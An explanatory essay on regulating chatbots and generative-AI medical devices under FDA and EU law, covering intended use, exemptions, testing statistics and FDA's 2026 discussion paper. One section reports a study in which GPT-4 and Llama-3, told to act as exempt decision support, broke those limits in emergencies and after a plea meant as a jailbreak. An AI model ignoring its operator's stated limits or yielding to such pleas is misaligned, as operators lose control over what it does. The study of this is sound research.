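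The evidence on whether OpenAI intends ChatGPT for medical use is mixed. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it called the model its best yet for health questions but also said that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional. It offers the same product to programmers, students and cooks. FDA could probably use the health claims to argue that OpenAI does intend a medical use, but it has not treated ChatGPT as a device. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper FDA wrote for its outside advisers, says that foundation models are generally not intended as devices, though a company that adapts one may create a device.

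A disclaimer is one piece of evidence about a product's intended use, and it is most effective when it is consistent with the other evidence. In July 2025 FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells a fitness band, about a feature that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP called it a wellness feature, but FDA answered that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company calls it.

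A disclaimer can help keep a product outside device law without changing how people use it. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, notes that general-purpose models come with disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions, while the public increasingly uses them for health decisions.

It is also unclear whether a chatbot's own words count as its developer's claims, because the rule on medical purpose dates from a time when products could not talk. MedTech Dive reports that William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. If a salesperson said that about a product, it would be evidence of a medical purpose.

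### Software that FDA leaves alone

Even software with a health purpose may fall outside device law. In December 2016 Congress excluded several types of software from the definition of a device, and in January 2026 FDA revised its guidance on two of them, wellness software and clinical decision support.

Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle is exempt if it is unrelated to disease, according to FDA's *Is the Software Function Intended For Maintaining or Encouraging a Healthy Lifestyle*. Some wellness products do relate to a disease, for example by helping people reduce their risk of a chronic condition. These may be devices, but FDA chooses not to enforce the rules if the product is only for general wellness and poses little risk. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists examples of acceptable claims, such as helping people lose weight, managing stress and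 improving the flow of "qi". According to the law firm Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the policy now expressly includes wearables that monitor physiological characteristics. FDA made this change six months after the letter to WHOOP, with no change in the statute.

Clinical decision support is software that helps someone make a medical decision. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

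1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

A chatbot that accepts pictures may have trouble meeting the first criterion. If a doctor types in a radiologist's written findings, the software may be exempt, but if it analyzes the scan itself, it is a device. FDA also counts ordinary pictures, such as a phone photo of a rash, as medical images when software analyzes them for a medical purpose.

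The third criterion excludes everything aimed at patients. FDA states that software that gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. One of its examples is software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose. FDA may decide not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. Under this policy, an answer about a drug dose needs more oversight when a patient reads it than when a doctor does, yet patients get such answers from general chatbots without any FDA oversight.

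FDA relaxed its enforcement of the third criterion in January. Software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options still fails the criterion, but FDA will not enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program can now suggest a single diagnosis from a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values when the alternatives are highly improbable. A language model can do much the same. FDA could withdraw this policy without Congress, so a company that relies on it has less security than one whose product is exempt by statute.

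The fourth criterion is the hardest for a language model to meet. At a town hall in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that a tool built on a language model may meet this criterion if it lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations. FDA suggests describing the data behind the software in plain language, so that doctors can judge whether the data represent their patients. But according to the agency's 2024 paper, developers of generative models typically cannot know everything in their training data. If a model cites studies, a doctor can use them to check its answer, but they are less help in finding what the answer left out.

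Software for emergencies generally fails the fourth criterion as well, because a doctor has no time to check its suggestions. In FDA's example, the agency would leave alone software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble, but not a version that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours. The reason is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much, which grows when they are in a hurry.

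### One model offered in four ways

A company could offer the same model, with identical weights, in four different ways. The table gives the likely legal answer for each.

| How a company offers the model | Device in the United States? | Device in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | No, in current practice | No, if the company makes no medical claims |
| Health feature for consumers | Unclear | Depends on the claims |
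| Tool for doctors | Often exempt | Usually yes |
| Diagnostic product | Yes | Yes |

ChatGPT is the first kind. The EU's Medical Device Regulation gives a company's own description even more weight than American law does, because it defines a product's purpose by what the manufacturer says in its labels, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, takes a similar approach. Its *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) says that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that a model adapted or directed toward medical purposes probably is one.

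ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, lets consumers connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, then ask about test results or prepare for an appointment. OpenAI says the feature is not for diagnosis or treatment. Helping someone eat better fits FDA's wellness policy, and an explanation of a medical term is hard to distinguish from one in a textbook. But a feature that reads a person's records and tells them whether to change a medicine is recommending treatment to a patient, which FDA's guidance treats as a device function. The product's name and its link to medical records make it harder to argue that it has no medical purpose.

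By September 2026, FDA had not authorized any device that uses generative AI, so ChatGPT Health was in use without device authorization. At launch, OpenAI did not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, also added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users personal wellness recommendations. The company told MedTech Dive that it did not need to submit the feature to FDA.

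OpenAI also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, which hospitals can give to their staff to answer clinical questions with citations. In the United States, such a tool can be exempt from medical device regulation if it handles only written information, shows its sources and is not used for emergencies. EU law has no equivalent exemption for software aimed at professionals. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is a medical device in the EU, normally in a class that requires review by a notified body.

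If a company offered the model for diagnosing disease from chest X-rays, it would clearly be selling a device. FDA has given breakthrough status to two features that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, one from Aidoc and one from a subsidiary of Radiology Partners. It has also admitted Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, to a pilot called TEMPO. Companies in the pilot do not need premarket authorization while they collect data from real use.

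Once a device maker in the EU has declared a medical purpose, it must also identify and reduce the product's risks. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that a language model's general capabilities conflict with that process, even after a company has fine-tuned the model for one task. The fine-tuned model can still perform other tasks.

### Telling a model to stay within the exemption

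A company might try to solve this by instructing the model to behave like exempt software. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tests whether that works. The figures here come from its 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*.

The researchers used the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. They began each conversation with a prompt in which they told the model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office and that FDA had not authorized it as a device. They also told it that it could support a professional's judgment but not replace it, and that giving a specific diagnosis or instruction would break the rules, especially in an emergency.

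The model then received three requests. The first was about preventive care for a hypothetical patient. The second described an emergency that varied by scenario: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose. The third was a plea from someone claiming to be an intern who did not know what to do. The researchers ran each of the five scenarios five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each request.

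Both models' final answers on preventive care followed the rules. In the emergencies, all 25 of GPT-4's responses broke them, as did 13 of Llama-3's (52%). After the intern's plea, 20 of GPT-4's responses (80%) and 9 of Llama-3's (36%) broke them. The plea was meant as a jailbreak, a message that gets a model to ignore its rules, but both models broke the rules less often after it.

Llama-3 also began to give forbidden advice in some preventive care conversations, then replaced the text with a refusal, presumably because a separate filter had caught it. Such a filter may be a better safeguard than a prompt, though the experiment was not designed to compare the two.

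The percentages are rough because five runs of one scenario are not independent tests. Both models are also now old. The more interesting problem is that many of the violations were good advice. GPT-4 recommended naloxone for the overdose and adrenaline for anaphylaxis. Bystanders can give both, and the patient might have died if the model had followed the prompt perfectly.

Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. But the preprint's list of selected recommendations includes Llama-3 advising aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, neither of which aspirin treats. Either the list contains a mistake or the judgment was too generous. Either way, checking whether a model followed the device rules did not show whether its advice was safe.

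The experiment shows that a company's declared limits can be a poor guide to what its product will do. FDA had raised the same concern in its 2024 paper, warning that uncertainty about a generative model's output could make it hard to confirm the bounds of a device's intended use, and so to choose a risk class. The experiment does not show that GPT-4 is legally a device, because that depends on the company's intent.

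### Regulating the claim, the function or the use

Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation in Dresden, and colleagues argued in a 2023 Nature Medicine paper that chatbots used for medical advice need approval as medical devices, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Dangerous chatbots*. Gilbert told MEDICA, a medical trade fair, that nobody could be certain of the quality or consistency of the clinical information in chatbots' answers, and that patients' safety required new frameworks.

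A later paper by the same group, *A future role for health applications of large language models* (2024), lists variable output, poor explainability and invented facts as obstacles to approval. Until developers overcome them, requiring approval could amount to banning chatbots from giving health advice.

*If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to chatbots that behave like therapists. The argument is stronger here than for general health advice, because a chatbot that holds regular sessions with someone who is depressed is doing a recognizable medical job, even if its developer calls it a companion. Regulators could define that job and test for it. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of companions and chatbots whether or not companies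 market them for health.

A test based on function works poorly for general chatbots because they perform nearly every function a little. A chatbot would become a medical device for heart disease, diabetes and depression as soon as it answered questions about them. Its developer might then block all health questions. That would protect some users from bad advice but deprive others of good advice, including people who cannot easily see a doctor.

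In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026) makes nearly the opposite objection, that treating AI as a device is a category error. The article, in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, is about medical AI in general. Kim compares FDA's approach to judging a drug by the safety of its capsule. Congress wrote the 1976 device law for physical objects. An engineer can inspect a catheter's width and strength and work out where else it would be safe to use, but nobody can do that with a neural network's weights. Two networks with the same design can also behave differently, so similarity to an older product is weak evidence of safety.

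Kim concludes that FDA should test medical AI as it tests drugs, or set up a new centre for it. The argument against relying on similarity to earlier devices is persuasive, but Kim exaggerates by saying that the 510(k) route has no testing requirements. FDA often asks for performance data, and problems with those data contributed to its holds on radiology applications. More importantly, drug-style trials would not help with a general chatbot, because a trial also needs a particular use to test.

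The remaining position is to regulate how a model is used rather than the model itself. FDA and MHRA do roughly this now, and the AI Now Institute also thought FDA methods fit best at the application level. This puts the burden on the company that chooses a medical purpose, which can find the right patients and run the right test. The approach works for the chest X-ray product, but not when someone asks a general chatbot about chest pain, because only the user has chosen a medical purpose.

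### How many tests open-ended use would need

Critics of the device analogy can argue more generally that device review shows a product works for a declared use, while a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can test. On this view, no such review can show that the model works.

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a chatbot fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations at one use, such as telling people whether two drugs are safe together. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is

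(1 − p)ⁿ.

The regulator wants a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to have at most a 5% chance of passing:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

A developer needs 2,995 tests without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Statisticians approximate this number with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the failure rate and gives 3,000.

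This is a strict test even for a good model. A model that fails once in 10,000 conversations has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests. The regulator could allow one failure, but the developer would then need to run about 4,700 tests.

Suppose the regulator lists 250 medical conditions, four kinds of user and five tasks, such as judging urgency or explaining a treatment. That makes 5,000 combinations in medicine alone. If each needs its own test, the total amount of testing depends heavily on the failure rate the regulator will accept.

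| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests for one use | Tests for 5,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 145,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 150 million |

These totals give 95% confidence in each result separately. If the model were just bad enough that it should fail the test for every one of the 5,000 uses, about 250 uses would still pass by chance. To be 95% confident in all the results together at the 1-in-1,000 level, the developer would need about 11,500 tests per use, or 58 million in total.

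Nobody could run 15 million tests with human participants, but a developer could run that many automated tests. Anthropic, for example, scanned 481 million transcripts in its search for unintended actions. Doctors could conceivably grade the answers, too. At five minutes each, 15 million answers would take 1.25 million hours, or a year's work for more than 600 doctors. A frontier developer could afford that once, but not for every update.

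FDA also accepts devices with failure rates much higher than 1 in 1,000. The stroke software ContaCT missed about one blockage in eight, which is closer to the first row of the table than to the third. Many authorized devices could not meet a 1 in 1,000 requirement if it were applied to them as well as to every use of a chatbot. The number of tests is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears.

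The assumptions behind the number are a bigger problem. The first is that the regulator's list of uses is complete. Users keep finding new uses, and any that aren't on the list don't get tested.

The calculation also assumes that test conversations resemble real ones. Kim cites a 2022 review of 86 radiology systems, 70 of which did worse on outside data than on their developers' own. The drop was 5% or less for about half the systems, but more than 20% for a few. Radiology scans are fairly uniform, whereas patients describe the same headache in many ways and leave out different details.

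Somebody must also be able to recognize a failure. This is easy if the model recommends ten times the right dose, but difficult if it reassures someone who later turns out to have cancer, because a good doctor might have done the same with the same information.

The results hold only for the model the developer tested. Kim describes a study in which researchers retrained a language model several times, changing only the random starting values of its final layer. The model's accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. A change control plan could reduce the number of repeat tests, but the developer would still have to find out which uses an update affected.

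Finally, multiplying by 5,000 is too pessimistic because it assumes that success at one use is no evidence about another. A model that handles drug interactions well for nurses will probably get the same facts right when a patient asks, even if it explains them badly. Its success with nurses is therefore some evidence, though perhaps weak, about how it will do with patients.

A regulator could avoid the multiplication by drawing one random sample from all of a chatbot's conversations. If 2,995 of them contained no failure, the overall failure rate would very probably be below 1 in 1,000, however many uses there were. But a chatbot with a low overall failure rate could still fail dangerously in a rare use. If one conversation in 10,000 were about insulin doses and the model got every one wrong, the sample would have a 74% chance of containing none of them.

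### Testing hazards instead of uses

Grouping uses by what could go wrong is more promising. Many conversations can end with a missed emergency, a dangerous dose or encouragement to self-harm. If a regulator could reduce 5,000 uses to 50 hazards, the developer would need about 150,000 tests instead of 15 million to check for error rates of 1 in 1,000. The regulator could also set a stricter limit for fatal errors than for minor ones. Medical licensing takes a similar shortcut, since no exam covers every patient, and FDA is considering a competency-based assessment for generative AI devices.

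Grouping works only if the conversations within a group are alike in the ways that cause failure. In Bean and colleagues' trial, two people described bleeding around the brain in similar words, and GPT-4o told only one of them to seek emergency care. Both conversations belong in the group used to test for missed emergencies. The model would have passed a test that included only the clearer description, so each group needs many versions of each case, written by people who do not know which words matter.

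Another reply is to limit what the model can do, whatever people use it for. Kim points out that drug trials establish safe doses, which partly protect patients when doctors prescribe a drug for another condition, and that medical AI has no equivalent. A limit on capabilities would be the nearest thing. Such a limit makes sense for weapons, because almost nobody should get help with them and experts can test thoroughly before release whether the model will give it. It suits medicine badly, because a nurse can use the same dosing information that could harm a patient who misreads it.

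The developer could instead offer only the uses it has tested and add a separate filter to block other requests. Testing the filter would be much easier than testing 5,000 uses. Kim would let FDA reject a 510(k) application because of what a device could do beyond its stated use. That would make a reliable filter almost a condition of approval for products built on general-purpose models.

The overdose scenario shows that restriction can cause harm, because a filter that blocks every untested question will sometimes block one whose answer could save a life. A regulator could require exceptions for emergencies, but errors are most harmful in those cases. Restriction also has little effect if it applies only to companies that admit to selling a medical product. A user refused by an approved health tool can put the same question to a general chatbot, which has no approval and no list of permitted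 uses.

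## The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI devices

In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper dated 18 August 2026, the FDA asked the public 26 questions about medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposal, and it sets no expectations, even provisional ones. The FDA left open whether current law would allow the approaches the paper describes.

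The paper matters because the device regulator itself doubts that its usual methods suit generative AI. FDA wrote that ways of evaluating software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not be appropriate for generative AI, in a passage that Digital Health Insights quotes. Critics of the device analogy make much the same point about chatbots.

FDA had been collecting advice since November 2024, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met for the first time. According to RAPS, members debated whether FDA, the manufacturers or the hospitals should be responsible for generative AI devices. Some questioned whether FDA should get involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. In *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, Al-Faruque (2025) reported that after the meeting the device makers' lobby group AdvaMed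 argued that FDA already had the powers it needed, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways.

The committee discussed mental health devices in November 2025. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations* reports that experts wanted the FDA to treat products sold directly to consumers differently from prescription devices with clinical oversight. They also wanted a clearer distinction between devices and wellness products.

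### A grid for rating risk

The FDA suggests rating each function of a device on a grid with two axes. The first axis is how far the software directs or takes action. At the low end, the software gives information, such as a risk score for future heart trouble, without pointing to any particular action. At the next level it directs someone to act, above that it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the high end it acts alone. The second axis is how badly a wrong output could hurt someone who relies on it.

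Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorized, lists some of the FDA's examples of low and high risk. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high-risk, even though the software only gives advice. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed strep infection is lower-risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself.

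The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that advice becomes more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The FDA also wants to consider how a conversation is likely to develop, because a chat can begin with general facts and end in instructions. The risk may be higher when the user is a patient or a generalist, who is less able than a specialist to spot a mistake.

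The grid resembles ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Lenz (2026) makes this comparison in *Regulating a Moving Target*, reasoning that errors are more likely to cause harm when fewer people are watching. But autonomy is only a rough substitute for probability, because a very accurate device that acts alone could hurt fewer people than an inaccurate one that only advises.

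Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the grid doesn't determine whether a function is a medical device. The grid also doesn't match its positions to FDA's three device classes or specify how much evidence each position would require.

### An imaginary chatbot for hip patients

Suppose a company sells a chatbot to adults who have had a hip replacement in the past six weeks. Patients describe their symptoms, and the chatbot tells them whether to wait, phone the surgical team or go to hospital. It runs on a general-purpose model that the company rents from a frontier developer.

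This chatbot would rank high on the FDA's grid. It directs action, nobody checks its advice before the patient reads it, and a missed blood clot can kill. The company could lower the risk by limiting the chatbot to explaining the hospital's leaflet on warning signs, but not by adding a disclaimer.

A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would not be safe either, because the FDA counts unnecessary escalation as a harm. Unnecessary escalation costs money, frightens patients and leads them to ignore later warnings. Suppose 10,000 patients use the chatbot, 200 of them have an emergency, and the company has to choose between two versions.

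| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to hospital | 97% | 99% |
| Other patients sent to hospital | 10% | 20% |
| Missed emergencies | 6 | 2 |
| Needless trips | 980 | 1,960 |

Version B misses four fewer emergencies but causes 980 more needless trips. It is the better product only if missing one emergency is at least as bad as 245 needless trips. Surgeons could argue sensibly about that number because they know these patients and what usually goes wrong. The grid counts both kinds of error but doesn't include a way to weigh one against the other.

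### Exams for software

The FDA's idea for testing such devices comes from how doctors are trained and licensed. Doctors sit exams, practise under supervision and then work independently with periodic checks. Nobody tests them on every case they might meet, and the FDA reasons that nobody could test a device with open-ended inputs on every case either.

Academics had already suggested holding generative AI to the standards clinicians meet in training. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* describes one such proposal, which would treat the technology as "a novel form of intelligence, not a traditional medical device". The FDA's version is more conservative because it still treats the technology as a device with an intended use and changes only the tests.

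The first stage is benchmarking, which uses standard tests and involves no patients. FDA lists ten things that benchmarks could cover, and the company would choose among them based on the device's use and risk. The right-hand column gives invented examples of tests for the hip chatbot.

| What FDA might want tested | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | A patient mentions breathlessness only in the fourth message |
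| Staying within its scope | A patient asks about a spouse's chest pain |
| Expressing uncertainty | A patient asks about a treatment on which surgeons disagree |
| Clinical knowledge | A patient on blood thinners asks which painkillers are safe |
| Gathering information | A patient reports calf pain and nothing else |
| Handling numbers | A patient types an impossible temperature |
| Communicating clearly | A patient who reads poorly asks about wound care |
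| Consistency | The same case ten times, then in different words |
| Performance across groups | The same symptoms in several dialects |
| Acting safely (agents only) | A booking system returns an error |

The company would set its scoring rules and pass marks beforehand. The graders, including any AI models used as graders, would have to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. The FDA also recognizes that public benchmarks can leak into training data or become too easy. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the agency asks whether outside organizations could keep secret test sets or run some of the tests themselves.

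The consistency tests are especially useful because a generative model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the chatbot sends 97% of test emergencies to hospital. If it always fails on the same 3% of cases, it will get the other 97% right in all ten runs. If its errors are random, it will get only 74% of cases (0.97¹⁰) right in all ten. The average score is the same, but the company can find and fix consistent failures, while random errors could affect any patient.

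### Confirmation in practice

A chatbot can do well on benchmarks and still fail the people who use it, as Bean and colleagues found. FDA is therefore considering a second stage, clinical confirmation, in real or realistic conditions. It lists five approaches, roughly in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients. For the hip chatbot, they could work like this:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the company runs the chatbot on messages that past patients sent to their surgical teams.
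2. In a shadow deployment, the chatbot processes new messages as they arrive, but its answers do not affect anyone's care.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the chatbot.
4. Clinicians judge the chatbot's advice in real cases.
5. In a prospective study, patients use the chatbot and researchers record what happens to them.

FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study. This chatbot probably would, because two cheaper methods would test its advice but not its ability to draw out symptoms, the stage at which much of the information was lost in Bean and colleagues' trial. Past patients were answering a nurse's questions, and a chatbot in a shadow deployment cannot ask its own. Actors could answer the chatbot's questions, though someone who has rehearsed an illness may describe it more clearly than a frightened patient does.

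FDA has not decided how large these tests should be, and asks for advice. Suppose the company wants to show that the chatbot misses fewer than 5% of emergencies, and the true figure is 3%. If it accepts a 5% risk of passing a chatbot that is exactly at the limit, and wants an 80% chance of passing this one, it needs about

n = (1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97))² / (0.05 − 0.03)² ≈ 630 emergencies.

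One patient in 50 has an emergency, so a prospective study would need about 31,500 patients to include 630 emergencies. A retrospective evaluation could take that many from hospital records. A sensible company would probably use old records to test whether the chatbot recognizes emergencies, and a smaller prospective study to test whether it can get the facts from patients.

The company also needs a benchmark for the chatbot. FDA's suggestions include a panel of qualified clinicians, a "median clinician in practice" and the care patients would get without the device. The choice could decide the result. Suppose nurses on a hospital's phone line recognize 98% of the emergencies they hear about, but one in ten patients with an emergency never calls. The phone line then catches 88% of all emergencies. If every patient used the chatbot and it recognized 97% of emergencies, it would do slightly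 worse than the nurses do on the calls they receive, but much better than the current phone service does overall.

Matching the median clinician is also a weaker standard than it sounds, because clinicians make different mistakes and a second nurse may notice what the first missed. A chatbot used across the country could make the same mistake everywhere.

The FDA notes that the right measure may be the performance of the human-AI team. Here the team is the patient and the chatbot, so an emergency would count as missed if the chatbot gave the right advice but the patient didn't understand it.

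### More uncertainty in exchange for monitoring

The FDA asks whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release if the company monitors the device more closely afterwards. The Pre-Cert pilot was meant to take this approach but never tested it.

Suppose FDA let the company release the hip chatbot after a study with only 100 emergencies, of which the chatbot missed three. The true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 7.6%. At that rate, the chatbot would miss about 48 of the next 630 emergencies, instead of the 19 it would miss at 3%. Those 29 extra misses are the possible harm from releasing it early. But the phone line would have missed about 74 of the same 630. Early release could therefore be right even in the pessimistic case if the chatbot replaces a service that bad, but the same uncertainty would be hard to justify if it replaces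 a good one.

Innolitics strongly favors the exchange, and would benefit from it because it builds monitoring systems for device makers. It argues that a study before release captures one version of a device at one moment, and that paying for the study can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to settle some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to rely on this in practice.

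FDA describes three ways for the company to monitor the device: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after major changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for signs that performance is drifting. Repeating the benchmarks would quickly reveal that the model had become worse, but not that the patients had changed. Clinicians reading real conversations could notice a change in the patients, but a random sample of 200 patients would include only about four with emergencies. If the chatbot's miss rate for emergencies had risen from 3% to 13%, the reviewers would have a 43% chance of seeing at least one miss among those four. They would learn more from the conversations of patients who ended up in hospital.

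The FDA also asks whether AI agents could do some of the monitoring, and how to evaluate them. An agent could read every conversation, which clinicians don't have time to do. But an agent built on the same model as the chatbot might miss the same problems, so its independence from the chatbot would matter as much as independence does for graders.

### When the model or the job changes

The company does not control the model it rents. The frontier developer might update the model, and the chatbot could then start giving different advice. The FDA asks how device makers should detect and respond to such updates. Innolitics suggests rerunning a fixed test every night. Hall Render recommends contracts that cover versions, advance notice of updates and audit rights.

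The hip company could insist on staying with one version of the model and test each new version before switching. That would work until the developer retired the old version, when the company would have to switch or close the service. Before then, the company would need to have its tests ready and know whether the FDA must approve the switch.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is considering a range of options for handling model changes, from a note in the device maker's own quality records to authorization before the change. A change control plan could cover some updates, but a device maker can hardly describe in advance how another company will change the model it supplies.

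Suppose the company also lets its chatbot act as an agent that books appointments, orders scans and adjusts blood thinners. FDA suggests that some tasks, such as coordinating care, may not be device functions at all, but adjusting a drug without a clinician's approval would put the chatbot near the top of both axes. FDA would want to know whether the agent detects when a tool has failed and waits for a person before doing something irreversible. Testing single answers would not show this, or how errors accumulate. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 90% of the time.

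FDA has not proposed separate rules for agents, and asks whether they need extra evaluation or oversight.

### Why FDA would test the product and not the model

FDA would evaluate the finished product as people will use it, not the foundation model alone. The hip chatbot's performance depends on its instructions, the documents it can look up, its safety filters and its interface as well as on the model. Two companies could build a good device and a dangerous one from the same model, so a high score for the model would be little evidence of how well either device works.

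But a device maker may know very little about the model. The FDA's possible solution is a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File", based on an existing programme. A model developer would give the FDA confidential information about the model, and with the developer's permission, device makers could refer to it in their applications. The file could cover the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care and its results for different groups of patients. It could also include a commitment to give notice of updates.

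If 20 companies built devices on one model, the FDA could use the same file for all 20 reviews, and no company would need to see the developer's secrets. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each company would still have to prove that its device was safe and effective.

FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer that filed might win customers in health care, but it would also give a regulator a list of its model's faults and promise to announce its updates. The EU AI Act requires developers to give information to companies that build on their models. A compulsory file would be more useful to FDA, though the agency might need a new law to require it.

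Under this arrangement, no one reviews the model itself. If a master file revealed a serious fault, FDA could refuse devices built on the model but could not stop the developer from offering the model to the public. The arrangement also excludes general chatbots. If someone asks ChatGPT whether to go to hospital with chest pain, the answer is as directive and consequential as one from a medical device, but the grid does not cover it.

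### What the commenters disagree about

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and device companies all responded.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the idea of the grid but does not want it to become a new classification system. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise rate similar products differently. It also worries that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. These are fair criticisms of the grid, which has axes but no scale for rating products along them.

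The Chamber also objects to treating products for patients as riskier by default. It thinks the rating should depend on whether there are adequate safeguards before an output affects a decision about care. The Chamber is right that software that helps a patient prepare for an appointment is less dangerous than software that tells the patient to change a medicine today. But the same reasoning supports a high rating for the hip chatbot, because its users get advice that no clinician has reviewed.

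The Chamber prefers to describe testing in terms of performance on specific tasks rather than "competency", which might imply that a device has general, human-like ability. The practical difference may be small, since FDA would fit the tests to each device's intended use anyway. But the word could matter in advertising, because a company whose chatbot had passed FDA's "competency" tests on hip patients might let customers think it was competent at medicine in general.

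Doctors and hospitals are more concerned about who is held accountable. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. In June it had adopted policies to keep AI under physicians' oversight (*AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, Physicians Practice, 2026).

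These two wishes conflict, because people who insist on overseeing a tool will find it hard to disclaim all responsibility for its mistakes. Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner* summarizes one answer, a proposal to license clinical AI. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for restricted or high-risk functions, and the developer would be liable where a model has some autonomy in lower-risk ones. This division fits the first axis of FDA's grid fairly well, but it would not neatly cover the hip chatbot, which is high-risk and has no supervising clinician.

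Monitoring is also disputed. MedTech Dive reported that AdvaMed, in comments on an earlier FDA request, opposed universal monitoring requirements and preferred a risk-based approach using existing quality rules. Device makers may welcome lighter review before release, but patients would get little in return unless the FDA could enforce the monitoring meant to replace it.

### Legal authority and the first clearance

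It is uncertain whether FDA could enforce this exchange. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before release appear to fit within existing processes, but those for monitoring afterwards may require new authority. FDA could therefore reduce its demands before release under current law, then find that it lacked the power to require the monitoring it expected in return.

The comment period closed on 19 October. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance, and in early November Reuter's article described a policy that FDA still planned to develop. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but important guidance came years later. In the meantime it made policy through individual decisions, and authorized the first change control plans in 2020.

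The clearance of a single device may already have begun the same process for generative AI. Innolitics reports that on 23 December 2025 FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that includes a large language model. That conflicts with MedTech Dive's September report that there was no such device, perhaps because the two count differently. According to Innolitics, the language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the decisions under a clinician's supervision.

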